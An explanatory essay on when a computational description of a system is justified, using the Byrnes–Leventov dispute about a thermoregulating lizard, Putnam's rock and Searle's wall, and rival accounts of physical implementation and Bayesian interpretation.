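# When is a computational description of a system justified? Mechanistic models and general principles as explanations of agent behaviour

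## The lizard dispute and the four kinds of claim

A computational description explains a system's behaviour in terms of the information it takes in, what it works out from that information, and how the result determines what it does next. Neuroscientists describe brains this way, biologists describe cells, and engineers describe thermostats and robots. Philosophers have long argued over what makes such a description true, because several usually fit the same behaviour. For example, we could describe an animal that keeps itself warm as running a learning algorithm, as having the goal of staying warm, or as one instance of a principle that covers every living thing. People who favour one of these descriptions tend to think the others add nothing, or they complain that the observer is imposing a model, which means attributing to the system a structure that comes from the observer's own choices.

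The complaint is sometimes right, but we can only tell when if we know what the description was meant to claim. Two careful people can disagree about that without noticing, as happened on the online forum LessWrong in a 2023 argument about an imaginary lizard.

### The exchange

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, asked readers to picture a cold-blooded lizard that goes to warm spots when it feels cold and to cool spots when it feels hot. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that its brain runs a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm, which learns which actions bring the most reward. The lizard's reward is the outside temperature when it feels cold and the negative of that temperature when it feels hot.

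Byrnes, a physicist by training who thinks about the brain with AI safety in mind, compared this with a description from active inference. In this theory, an agent holds beliefs about the future and acts to make its observations match them. The lizard implicitly "predicts" that its body temperature will stay constant and moves about to make the prediction come true. Byrnes thought that describing the behaviour as prediction added confusion and no benefit. He was criticising the free energy principle (FEP) more broadly, which is the claim that one can describe any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings as minimising a quantity called variational free energy.

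Roman Leventov, who defends active inference, replied that imposing an RL algorithm on the lizard's brain and body was no more justified than imposing active inference on them. He said that neither should count as the default description, and that ordinary scientific work would establish which algorithm predicted the lizard's behaviour better. He also gave a reason to prefer active inference whatever the outcome, which was that it is more general. By his account, RL is a limiting case of active inference but not the reverse, so a lizard that acts like an RL agent already conforms to active inference.

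Byrnes thought that Leventov had missed the stipulation, so he restated it using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm. He supposed that someone looked into the lizard's brain and found neurons carrying out every step of PPO as the textbook gives it. One group of ten thousand neurons would calculate how far the lizard's new way of choosing actions had drifted from its old one, and another group would double a penalty whenever the drift grew too large. Byrnes granted that real lizard brains don't do this, but he said that they could in principle, and that a person who described such a brain as running PPO would not be imposing an interpretation on it. He thought that someone who described the lizard as "predicting" a constant temperature would be much further from understanding it.

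Leventov admitted that he had skipped over the stipulation. He granted that a gears-level account was more precise, but argued that a bird's-eye view, which describes the system by a general principle and leaves out the internal steps, supplies concepts for thinking about agency in general, whereas "reward" is a concept only for RL agents. The discussion of the lizard ended there, with both men's views largely unchanged.

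### Policy, reward and belief

An algorithm is a definite series of steps that turns inputs into outputs. Two algorithms can give the same outputs for the same inputs without sharing any steps. For example, one child may work out six times four by repeated addition, while another recalls the answer from the times table.

In RL it pays to keep three things apart. The reward is a number that arrives after an action. The policy is the rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation, or how likely it is to do it. The learning algorithm changes the policy in the light of the rewards. In a very simple version, the lizard stores a value *Q* for each pairing of a situation with an action, and after each action it revises that value:

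*Q*(new) = *Q*(old) + α × (*r* − *Q*(old))

Here *r* is the reward and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a cold lizard values "walk to the flat rock" at 20, and the rock turns out to be at 30 degrees. Byrnes's rule gives a reward of 30, so if α is 0.1, the new value is 21. More advanced algorithms also count the rewards the agent can expect later, and PPO adjusts the policy directly instead of keeping a table like this one, but they all still separate reward, policy and learning.

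That division matters because people call a lizard "an RL agent" on two different grounds. A lizard that hatched with a good policy and never changed it would move between sun and shade just as well as one that had learned to, but only the lizard that learned would have run an RL algorithm.

Active inference uses the vocabulary of probability instead. A belief, in this technical sense, is a probability distribution, and the ideal way to revise one is Bayesian updating: the probability of a hypothesis *H* after some evidence *E* is

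*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*E*)

Suppose a lizard starts with a probability of 0.3 that a certain rock is warm. Warm rocks lie in the sun 80 per cent of the time and cool ones 20 per cent, and this rock lies in the sun. The updated probability that it is warm is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. This is a normative model, which describes what an ideal reasoner would do. It doesn't establish whether anything in a real lizard carries out the multiplication, though Byrnes has no objection to people asking. He calls it a substantive hypothesis, which might be true or false, that the cortex and thalamus of mammals perform approximate Bayesian inference.

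### What "gears-level" means

*Gears in understanding* (Valentine, 2017) introduced the phrase both men used, as a name for how tightly the parts of a model constrain one another. It offers three tests. If the model turned out to be false, how much else could you infer? How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is accurate but one of its variables has a different value? If you forgot the value of one variable, could you work it out from the rest?

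The standard illustration is an opaque box with a gear sticking out at each end. If you turn the left gear counterclockwise, you can't predict which way the right one will turn. By watching it, you learn at most whether the chain inside has an odd or even number of gears. Once the box is open, you can see that each gear drives its neighbour in the opposite direction, so the direction of one fixes the direction of all. If Joe, who looked inside earlier, insists that the last gear turns the other way, either he or your model is wrong, however many people agree with him. If the gear does turn Joe's way, your model can be wrong in only a few ways. For example, one gear may sit on a track and slide instead of rotating.

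Valentine says explicitly that having gears is a property of models, not of the world, and that it would be a type error to say the world is made of gears. The essay's section "Gears-ness is not the same as goodness" adds that accuracy is a separate virtue, that a loosely connected model may still be worth using, and that most models of people are loosely connected. A detailed PPO model of a real lizard's brain would easily pass all three tests, but it would be false. A fully written-out active inference model, with equations linking beliefs to actions, would also do well on them. The tests therefore cannot show which of the two models is true of the animal.

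Byrnes needs a stronger requirement, which John Wentworth (2019) gives in *Gears vs Behavior*. A gearbox with three gears and a gearbox with five can respond to the crank in the same way. A statistical model trained on hundreds of thousands of turns of the crank might predict the wheel's motion very well but give no grounds for choosing between the two boxes. On Wentworth's account, a gears-level model makes predictions about the inside of the system, so it could predict all the visible behaviour correctly and still be proved wrong when someone opens the box. LessWrong's reference page for the term, *Gears-Level*, gives both Valentine's account and Wentworth's, though a model can easily satisfy one and fail the other. In the lizard dispute, "gears-level" means both that the parts of the model constrain one another and that they match parts of the brain.

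### Levels and stances

The argument draws on two older schemes. In one, the neuroscientist David Marr held that an information-processing system has to be understood at three levels. The top level is the computational theory, which states what the system computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm, and the bottom level is the hardware. Marr's example was a cash register. It adds because of what we expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, splitting them into two piles should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Only addition meets all these conditions. The register may add decimal digits from right to left, carrying as it goes, and a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm in very different hardware.

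The scheme took a while to settle. Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, listed four levels, with separate levels for the mechanisms an algorithm is committed to and the hardware that realises them. Tomaso Poggio recalled that when they first discussed the levels in the spring of 1976, the top one was simply the organism's behaviour, and that Marr insisted, correctly in Poggio's view, on replacing behaviour with computation. The change matters because a record of where a lizard goes at what temperature describes its behaviour, but not what problem the lizard is solving by going there or why that problem is the one that matters.

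Marr called his bottom level "hardware implementation". In the philosophy of computation, "implementation" instead means the relation between a physical system and a computation it actually carries out. The claim that a lizard's brain implements PPO therefore concerns both Marr's middle level, the algorithm, and its relation to the neurons.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described three strategies of prediction, which he called stances. You take the physical stance when you predict what an alarm clock will do from its materials and the laws of physics. You take the design stance when you ignore the materials, assume that the clock works as its makers intended, and expect it to ring at the time set on the dial. That assumption would fail if the clock were pumped full of liquid helium, and you would have to return to the physical stance. You take the intentional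 stance when you treat something as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predict that it will act on them. People constantly do this with one another. It works to some extent even on a thermostat, which will turn off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough.

Dennett anticipated the objection that the intentional stance can be applied to almost anything. A lectern in a lecture hall can be described as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants only to stay there, which it does. Dennett replied that the stance gives us no predictive power here that we lacked before, since we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its desires to match. That makes the description trivial, meaning that it fits the lectern only because a similar description would fit nearly any system.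 Where the stance does add predictive power, he held, its success is an objective fact, even though we are free to choose whether to adopt it.

Both schemes are useful for classifying a description, but we first need to establish what someone is claiming when they call the lizard a reinforcement learner, and neither scheme is fully sufficient for that.

### First step: say which kind of claim it is

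Descriptions like those in the lizard dispute make at least four kinds of claim, and the same sentence can often express any of them.

| Kind of claim | What it comes to for the lizard |
|---|---|
| As-if | It moves about as though it were maximising warmth when cold and coolness when hot. |
| Implementation | Its brain holds the quantities of a particular RL algorithm and changes them by that algorithm's steps. |
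| General principle | Like everything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, it fits a description as a minimiser of free energy. |
| Function | It shuttles between sun and shade because doing so kept its ancestors at a workable temperature. |

What separates them is the evidence that would count against each.

An as-if claim concerns only what a system does, so only behaviour can count for or against it. Real lizards behave much like the imaginary one. *Regulation of body temperature in the blue-tongued lizard* (1967) reports that lizards able to move between surroundings at 15 and 45 degrees Celsius went back and forth, keeping their colon and brain temperatures between 30 and 37 degrees. The claim that they act as though they were keeping to a moderate temperature would have been false if they had stayed in the heat, but no anatomical finding could make it false.

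As-if claims are weak because they are easy to rescue. If a lizard stayed at 45 degrees until it died, someone could always say that it must have wanted to be very hot, and the lizard would then be no different from the lectern. The claim can be tested only if the person making it names the preferred range before watching. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, added a a further condition, that talk of wants and beliefs adds to our understanding when it unites many different behaviours, triggered by different sensory inputs, that no single mechanism unites. A thermostat fails this condition because one mechanism covers everything it does. A lizard that only walks between two boxes may well fail it too. There would be a better case for saying that a lizard has the goal of staying warm if it also basked, burrowed and changed its posture, each in response to different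 cues.

An implementation claim is about a system's internal workings, so it can be false even if the system behaves perfectly. However well the lizard kept its temperature, it would not be running the simple algorithm with the *Q* values if its brain contained no state that tracked the value of walking to the rock, or if cutting off the reward signal made no difference to its later choices.

The 1967 experiment provides a small piece of such evidence. The experimenters implanted devices that could heat or cool part of the brain stem directly. This is an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a system to see what depends on it. When they heated the brain stem to 41 degrees, the lizards left the hot surroundings at a colon temperature one or two degrees lower than usual. When they cooled it to 25 degrees, the lizards stayed longer. The decision to leave therefore depends on the temperature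 of the brain stem, so colon temperature alone cannot set the exit point. This finding is evidence about the mechanism, but it helps little in judging claims about RL, because a fixed rule ("leave when the brain is this hot") and a learned policy that took brain temperature as an input would both give the same result.

A general principle is much harder to refute. If it holds for everything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, then neither the behaviour of a surviving lizard nor any wiring diagram can refute it. A mistake in the mathematics could count against it, as could the discovery that the lizard doesn't meet the conditions the principle assumes. People more often go wrong when they draw a specific conclusion from the principle. Byrnes tests such conclusions by imagining the simplest thing that maintains itself and does not do what the principle supposedly implies. For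 example, a creature in perfectly uniform surroundings would maintain itself and have no warm spots to learn. The claim that a lizard must, by the FEP, learn where its warm spots are therefore needs a further premise about lizards or their habitat.

A claim about function concerns history, which for an animal is natural selection and for an artefact is the designer's purpose. Suppose shuttling spread among the lizard's ancestors because moving animals met more prey, and the steadier temperature was a side effect. Then thermoregulation would not be the function of shuttling, even though shuttling does keep a lizard's temperature steady. Breakdown is no evidence against a claim about function. If a lizard with a damaged brain stem stays in the sun and overheats, the as-if claim is false of that lizard, but its brain stem may still have the function of getting it into the shade, just as the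 function of a stopped clock is still to tell the time.

### Where Byrnes and Leventov miss each other

Much of the dispute arises because Byrnes and Leventov are discussing different kinds of claim. Byrnes stipulates that the lizard's brain runs an RL algorithm, which is an implementation claim, and the PPO version makes this unmistakable. Leventov's first reply proposed to find out which algorithm better predicts the lizard's behaviour, which is the standard for an as-if claim. By that standard, Leventov was right that RL has no special standing, because an observer has to judge each description by how well it predicts. But Byrnes's claim is about which algorithm the brain runs, and the thought experiment already stipulates the answer.

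Other remarks in the same discussion support this reading. Leventov wrote that saying what the brain "is" had realist connotations, and that he preferred to stay on the instrumentalist side, taking the intentional stance towards the whole person to predict what they do. Byrnes wrote that if part of the brain is literally, mechanistically a feedback controller, we should call it one.

Leventov's argument from generality is a different kind of claim. If active inference contains RL as a limiting case, then finding PPO in the lizard's neurons would not refute it, and Byrnes's thought experiment is not an objection to it. But the same generality makes it unclear what the label "active inference agent" excludes. Leventov held that applying it to a mechanical thermostat wired to a heater would be unhelpful but not incorrect, much as it is correct to call every group in algebra a semigroup, which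 has to meet fewer conditions. Byrnes, who would have picked the thermostat as a clear example of a self-regulating system that is not an active inference agent, then asked for an example of anything to which the label would be *incorrectly* applied.

Yet Leventov also describes active inference as an algorithm that adds to the FEP the assumptions that an agent has beliefs about the future and selects its actions based on them. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. If a thermostat's bent strip of metal meets those assumptions, they require nothing in particular of a system's internals, and "the lizard does active inference" is close to a general principle. If they do require something internal, such as states that represent future temperatures and affect the choice of action, the thermostat does not meet them, and a lizard running textbook PPO very likely doesn't either.

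"Reinforcement learning" (RL) can also be used so broadly that it tells us as little about lizards as the FEP does. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that one can describe any subsystem of any physical system, mathematically, as an ideal RL agent. Byrnes had told the same participant earlier that he thinks of RL as a family of algorithms, not as a definition of an agent. He therefore uses the term for claims about implementation, and a look inside the brain could prove him wrong only because he uses it that way.

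So Byrnes is right about the lizard he described, but only because he stipulated how its brain works. Leventov's complaint still has some force for actual lizards. Nobody has found PPO in a lizard, and a zoologist who watched one move between sun and shade and concluded that its brain was running RL would be making an implementation claim with evidence only for an as-if claim. Byrnes and Leventov also have a substantive disagreement about whether general concepts are worth having once the mechanism is known, which the lizard example can't settle.

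The quickest way to find out which kind of claim someone is making is to ask what discovery would make them take it back. Byrnes would take his back if someone opened the brain and found that the algorithm's steps were missing. This assumes that an observer who matched groups of neurons to the lines of an algorithm would have discovered the match, rather than created it by choosing which neurons to count as which line.

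## Could the description have been false? Mapping computations onto physical systems

To match groups of neurons to the lines of an algorithm, an observer needs a mapping, which assigns physical states to computational states. A laptop's mapping is known because its engineers decided in advance which voltages would count as 1 and which as 0. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, call such machines constructed computers and contrast them with brains, cells and insect colonies, for which nobody specified a mapping beforehand. An observer of these systems has to infer a mapping or impose one. An observer with enough freedom in choosing the mapping could make almost any description fit, and a description that fits for that reason could not have been false.

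### The simple mapping account

The least demanding theory of implementation is the simple mapping account. The philosopher Hilary Putnam held an early version of it in the 1960s. Curtis-Trudel's *Computation in Context* states it as two conditions. First, the system's detailed physical states can be sorted into types, with each type assigned to a state of the computation. Second, if the computation's rules lead from *s*1 to *s*2, then whenever the system is in a physical state assigned to *s*1, it goes into a physical state assigned to *s*2.

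The account works well for ordinary computers. It also explains how brass wheels and transistors can carry out the same computation, since neither condition depends on what the system is made of. But an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* shows how easy the two conditions are to meet.

As a rock warms in the morning sun, its temperature rises from *T* to *T*+1, *T*+2 and *T*+3. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so if we feed its output back in as its next input, it produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. If we assign the temperatures *T* and *T*+2 to 0, and *T*+1 and *T*+3 to 1, the rock also goes through the states 0, 1, 0, 1. On the simple mapping account, the rock has therefore run a NOT gate with feedback.

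### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam later turned against the idea that the mind is a computation, and in 1988 he published a proof that the trick with the rock works for practically any physical system. The proof concerns finite-state automata, abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. He began with automata without inputs, whose next state depends only on the present one. Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* roughly as follows.

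1. Take any ordinary object, such as a rock, between 12:00 and 12:07. Its maximal state at a given moment is its complete physical condition at that moment.
2. The rock is never in the same maximal state twice. Putnam's reason was that radiation and gravity from some natural clock always reach it, so something about it is always different from before.
3. Divide the period into seven minutes. Let *s*1 be the set of all the maximal states the rock passes through in the first minute, *s*2 the set for the second, and so on up to *s*7. Since no maximal state recurs, the sets don't overlap.
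4. Choose an automaton. Putnam chose one that alternates between two states, A and B, and so runs ABABABA over seven steps.
5. Define the physical state *a* as "*s*1 or *s*3 or *s*5 or *s*7" and the physical state *b* as "*s*2 or *s*4 or *s*6". Assign *a* to A and *b* to B.

The rock then goes through *abababa*, as the automaton requires. A different automaton needs only a different grouping of the same seven sets. If it runs ABCABCA, we group *s*1, *s*4 and *s*7 together, then *s*2 and *s*5, then *s*3 and *s*6. So any system that never repeats a state implements every automaton without inputs, at least over whatever period we choose to observe.

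Putnam accepted that a rock can't implement an automaton with inputs and outputs, because it doesn't take the inputs or give the outputs. But he argued that any system with the right outward behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers uses two automata to illustrate how odd this is. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other works out whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. By Putnam's argument, anything that implements the first also implements the second.

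This would erase the distinction between as-if claims and implementation claims. A lizard that shuttled correctly between sun and shade would be running PPO, a fixed rule and every other algorithm that produces the same shuttling, and we could learn nothing more by examining its brain. Putnam drew the parallel conclusion that functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of functional organisation, would collapse into behaviourism.

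The philosopher John Searle reached a similar result with a much simpler argument. He argued that under the right interpretation the wall of a room runs WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern among the wall's molecules will match the program's structure. Putnam's proof is about how easily we can find mappings, but Searle went further and concluded that computation is never a fact about the physics of a system and exists only relative to an observer. Chalmers replied that observers have only a limited choice. Most systems implement several automata, and we can pick the one that interests us, but whether a system implements any particular one is an objective matter once we have a decent account of implementation.

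Without such an account, we can't explain a system's behaviour by the algorithm it runs. Suppose a laptop takes time proportional to *n*² to sort a list of *n* numbers. We would normally explain this by saying that it runs selection sort rather than mergesort, which takes time proportional to *n* log *n*. Curtis-Trudel points out that this explanation fails if the laptop implements every sorting algorithm at once. A robot crossing an obstacle course raises a similar problem. Whichever path it took, some path-finding algorithm it "implements" would have chosen that path, so our account of its past behaviour can never be wrong and we have no basis for predicting what it will do next.

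### What the system would have done

The usual response is to restrict the mappings. Chalmers and Jack Copeland objected that Putnam's mapping covers only what happened, and that an implementation must also get right what would have happened in other circumstances. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of multiplication. A process that we can map onto 3 × 3 = 9 on one occasion is multiplying only if it would also have reliably given the right answers to other inputs.

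Chalmers finds two faults in Putnam's mapping of an automaton onto a rock. First, the rock's actual transitions are unreliable, since a small change in its surroundings at 12:03 could have sent it into a state outside the mapping. Putnam had argued that the rock's state determined what came next, but his calculation also used information about the surroundings during the next minute. Second, the mapping omits transitions that never occurred. An automaton's rules may include a transition from C to D even if this run never visits C, and nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule. Putnam therefore matched the rock to only one run of the automaton, which is not enough to show that the rock implements it.

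The rock in the sun fails for the same reason. If a cloud had come over while the rock was at *T*, the rock might have stayed at *T*, and a 0 would have followed a 0. In the evening it would have cooled to *T*−1, which has no label.

But Chalmers himself shows that the counterfactual requirement is easy to satisfy. Suppose the object contains a clock, which goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays in whatever position someone puts it. We map the clock's states, with the dial at 1, onto the automaton's actual run. If that run never reaches some of the automaton's states, we map the start of a run with the dial at 2 onto one of them, and repeat with new dial positions until every state is covered. The mapping then satisfies every counterfactual. A rock might well have both parts, with regular radioactive decay as the clock and a few scratches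 on its surface as the dial.

Chalmers argues that such mappings are easy to construct for automata without inputs because these automata have hardly any structure to match. Each is just a line of states that ends in a loop, or a few such lines. Inputs make a mapping harder to construct because the same state can lead to different next states, but it is still possible if the system also keeps a record of all its inputs. With a dial and such a record, the device that always outputs zero implements the prime tester. This matters for animals because they have memories. A mapping from an animal's whole brain state to the state of an algorithm could use the traces of everything the animal had felt, whether or not the brain ever performed the algorithm's steps.

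### Causes and separate parts

On causal accounts, each physical state must cause the next. This rules out the rock in the sun, because the sun, rather than *T*, causes *T*+1. It doesn't rule out the clock, whose states reliably produce one another, so Chalmers also required separate components. He replaced the automaton's single overall state with a list of substates, each of which must correspond to its own region of the physical system. The rules must hold for every combination of substates.

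A computation with three parts, each of which can be 0 or 1, has eight overall states. A system implements it only if each part has its own region, and changing one region while leaving the other two alone always has the effect the rules prescribe. In Byrnes's PPO lizard, the drift and the penalty would need separate regions, with the penalty depending on the drift in the right way. A record of past inputs is no longer enough, because a region that records only its own history can't respond to changes in the others. For such records to work, every region would have to store the previous contents of all three, so the system would triple in size at every step. After a hundred steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size.

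That rules out any false implementation we could meet in practice. Chalmers was still bothered that such implementations are logically possible, because he thought they lacked the right causal structure. He left open what further condition would exclude them. He also worried about excluding genuine implementations. For example, a computer with virtual memory moves data around, so a component of the program may have no fixed place in the hardware. A brain that stored two quantities in overlapping groups of cells would raise a similar difficulty.

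The causal account still openly allows that every physical system implements some computation. Even a rock implements an automaton with one state. Chalmers thought this harmless because very few systems implement any given complicated automaton, so the claim that a brain does is still substantial. Critics reply that digital computers then compute in the same sense as hurricanes, which makes it hard to see what is special about computers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a more technical challenge from neural networks, a stronger triviality argument against causal mappings.

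### Meaning and function

Semantic accounts add that computational states must represent something. They can deny that the rock computes because its temperature represents nothing to anyone, but this argument depends on what counts as representation. If carrying information is enough, the temperature represents how long the sun has been up, and the rock meets the requirement. If representation is a matter of free interpretation, all of Searle's conclusions follow again. Another objection is that computer science defines its computations without mentioning what their symbols stand for.

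Meaning does help with a problem that causes and counterfactuals don't solve. Suppose a circuit outputs 5 volts when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It computes AND if 5 volts counts as 1, and OR if 5 volts counts as 0. The causes and counterfactuals are the same on both readings, but a person who knew what the voltages stood for in a larger machine could choose between them. *Implementation and Interpretation* (Williams, 2023) argues that we should separate the question of whether a physical system realises a given formal structure from the question of what it computes in doing so. On that view, semantic theories answer the second question and don't really compete with causal theories.

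The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account defines computation by function instead of meaning. On this account, a computing system is a mechanism whose organised parts have the function of processing something according to a rule. The rule must concern only features that different materials could share, just as voltages and gear positions can both carry digits. A rock in the sun has no parts with functions, so it computes nothing.

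*Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) makes a similar point about a moving rock, whose path carries information about the forces on it but doesn't compute them. The balls in Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli's proposed billiard-ball computer obey the same mechanics as the rock. The difference is that someone has arranged the balls and walls so that collisions perform logical operations.

Piccinini's account can explain mistakes. If a faulty calculator gives 5 for 2 + 2, the causal account implies that it has correctly computed some other function, whereas on Piccinini's account it has failed to add. But his account requires us to know what the parts are for. In a lizard's brain, that is a claim about history, which is hard to establish, and an observer who assigned functions to suit a favoured algorithm would be imposing a model indirectly. A circuit's function can also leave open whether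 it computes AND or OR, unless its role in a larger system settles the question.

### Short mappings and hidden work

Putnam's mappings are also suspicious because the mapping, not the rock, supplies the whole computation. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* shows this with a list of whole numbers. If we assign the first step of any computation to 1, the second to 2, and so on, the list "runs" the computation as well as the rock does. But to write the mapping down, we must already have worked out every step.

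Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, proposes comparing rival interpretations by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce them. A legitimate mapping for a digital circuit, such as "anything near 5 volts is a 1", stays the same length however long the circuit runs, whereas a mapping that lists the steps of a complicated computation generally grows with the run. Wolpert and Korbel suggest a related safeguard, limiting the time or memory a computer would need to apply the mapping, so that a hard computation can't be done in the mapping itself.

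Shortness alone does not exclude the rock in the sun, though, because "even temperatures are 0 and odd ones are 1" is about as short as a mapping could be, supposing that *T* is even. Millhouse's proposal excludes it by also requiring that whatever would be true of the abstract machine under other circumstances have a counterpart that is true of the physical system. The measure is also limited in practice, because no general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. We can say that one mapping is shorter than another we have thought of, but rarely that it is the shortest possible.

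### The robust mapping account

The most elaborate recent proposal is Anderson and Piccinini's, in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). They require, as others do, that physical states correspond to each value of each variable in the computation and that the transitions match. Their main addition is a condition they call physical-computational equivalence, which requires each physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state assigned to it.

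We can measure how badly the rock fails. Suppose we know only that the rock is at one of the four stages of its run, each equally likely. Identifying the stage takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. The exact temperature gives us both bits, since *T*+2, for example, occurs only at the third stage. The label gives us one, because a 0 could mean the first stage or the third. Because the temperature gives twice as much information about the stage as the label does, the mapping is not robust and the rock implements no gate.

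In a working gate, by contrast, the output may be 4.9 volts at one moment and 5.1 at another. Both count as high, and knowing which of the two occurred doesn't help an engineer predict the next digits. This is why the engineer can legitimately group the two voltages together but not *T* and *T*+2.

The condition also deals with Chalmers's clock, whose reading always shows how many steps have passed. Kersten (2026), in a review of *The Physical Signature of Computation*, explains that Anderson and Piccinini grade descriptions as weak, robust or strong. An automaton built in Chalmers's way gets a weak description at best, since its states and transitions match but the information doesn't. A strong description also requires that some agent could use the system to compute. Anderson and Piccinini hold that a robust description is enough for implementation, so their account includes systems that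 nobody could ever use. They also conclude, against Chalmers, that many physical systems implement no computation.

Even this condition doesn't determine whether the circuit computes AND or OR. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 leaves every amount of information the same, so if one mapping meets the condition, the other does too.

It is less clear how much the account helps with brains. In a commentary on the book, Williams objected that Anderson and Piccinini use mappings to explain artefacts but fall back on the mechanistic account for the nervous system. Kersten likewise wonders how the robust account fits the way neuroscientists build models. Anderson and Piccinini regard the two accounts as complementary and say finding the signature of a computation in neural tissue is a task for empirical research.

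That reply is fair as far as it goes, but the research may be difficult. Many neurons fire less and less as a stimulus continues. If a high rate and a slightly lower one both count as "1", the exact rate still reveals how long the neuron has been active. This is the same flaw as in the rock's mapping, on a smaller scale. Someone would have to decide how much surplus information a real brain may carry before its mapping stops being robust.

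### Whether there has to be one criterion

Curtis-Trudel doubts that we need to rule out strange mappings. He compares computing with counting. A pile of playing cards is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs, and with some ingenuity we could divide it up to get almost any number. This doesn't make counting trivial, because we decide what to count before we start. In the same way, he says, a system implements a computation only relative to a labelling scheme, which groups its physical states and assigns values to the groups. Once we fix the scheme, whether a circuit computes AND is an empirical question, and the answer may be no.

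Curtis-Trudel thinks that engineers and scientists usually have good reasons for their schemes for mapping physical states onto computational ones. Circuit designers group voltages in the way that makes a device reliable. For a brain, a scheme has to fit the known anatomy and connect properly with what the animal senses and does. Causal and semantic accounts then become advice about which schemes suit which purposes. He admits that two groups of scientists could then seem to disagree about whether a system computes when they are only using different schemes.

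His comparison is persuasive for schemes that consist of a general rule, such as "count the packs" or "near 5 volts is a 1". It is less persuasive for Putnam's scheme, because Putnam built his labelling from the states that the rock went through between 12:00 and 12:07. Curtis-Trudel says that once we fix this labelling, we can predict the rock's next state from its present one. But at 12:08 the rock will be in a state that has no label, and we can't predict which label it will get because we choose the label only after seeing the state.

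The disagreement about whether computation needs a single criterion matters less to a working scientist than one might expect. Curtis-Trudel needs the scheme to be in place before the evidence arrives. Copeland, who does want to exclude bad mappings, objected to Putnam's mapping because Putnam constructed it to fit a computation that was already given.

### Second step: fix the mapping before the run

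Someone who claims that a system implements an algorithm should therefore write the mapping down first, as a rule that covers states the system has not yet been in. The rule should be simple enough that applying it doesn't amount to carrying out the algorithm. They should then ask what the system would do from other starting states and with other inputs, and test as many of those cases as possible.

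For the rock, the rule might be that even temperatures count as 0 and odd ones as 1, with readings taken at fixed intervals. If we then put the rock in the shade, where its temperature hardly changes, and get 0 followed by 0, the claim that it runs a NOT gate is false, because a NOT gate would turn 0 into 1.

Suppose a neuroscientist suspects that a group of the lizard's cells stores *Q*, the value of walking to the flat rock in the simple learning algorithm from the first section. She uses one set of recordings to work out how firing rates translate into values, then keeps that translation fixed. By the first section's arithmetic, a 30-degree rock should raise a cold lizard's stored value from 20 to 21. If the rock had been at 10 degrees, the value should have fallen to 19. If the value had started at 40, a 30-degree rock should have lowered it to 39. A mapping that only listed what the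 cells did on one occasion could not be used to predict the last two results.

If the recordings don't match these figures, a neighbouring group of cells might have been storing *Q* instead. But that is a new mapping, and she would need new trials to test it.

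## When a system can be read as having beliefs and goals

The neuroscientist with the recordings was looking for a stored number, but someone who says the lizard believes the rock is warm, or wants to warm up, attributes to it a state that is *about* something outside the lizard. That claim is harder to check because we have to say what the state is about as well as where to find it. But we also gain a new test, because beliefs should change in particular ways when evidence comes in.

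Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, turned this test into a definition. They start with a machine, meaning anything whose internal state changes in response to inputs. An interpretation map assigns each internal state a belief, which is a probability distribution over some hidden feature of the world. The observer also supplies a model, which gives the probability of each input for each value of that feature. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever the machine receives an input, the belief assigned to its new state is the Bayesian update of the old state's belief on that input.

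### A counter that learns about a coin

One of their examples is a device that counts the results of coin tosses. Its state is a pair of numbers (*a*, *b*), which we can start at (1, 1). Heads adds one to *a* and tails adds one to *b*. Let *h* be the coin's bias, its probability of landing heads. We read the state (*a*, *b*) as the distribution Beta(*a*, *b*), which gives each possible bias a weight proportional to

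*h*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *h*)^(*b*−1)

and has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). At (1, 1) every bias has the same weight and the mean is 1/2.

Suppose the coin lands heads. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the weight of each bias by the probability of heads given that bias, which is *h*. The first exponent goes up by one, so the posterior is Beta(*a*+1, *b*). The device also moves to the state (*a*+1, *b*), to which our map assigns the same distribution. Heads therefore takes the device from (1, 1) to (2, 1) and the mean from 1/2 to 2/3. Tails works the same way with the second exponent. The match holds for every state and both inputs, including those that never occur, unlike the match in Putnam's labelling of the rock.

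The device only adds one to a number. A neuroscientist who opened it up to look for the multiplication in Bayes' rule would not find it, but the interpretation would still be consistent. The interpretation is therefore a weaker claim than the implementation claim that a system calculates with Bayes' rule. It is stronger than an as-if claim, because it depends on how the system's internal states change and not only on its behaviour.

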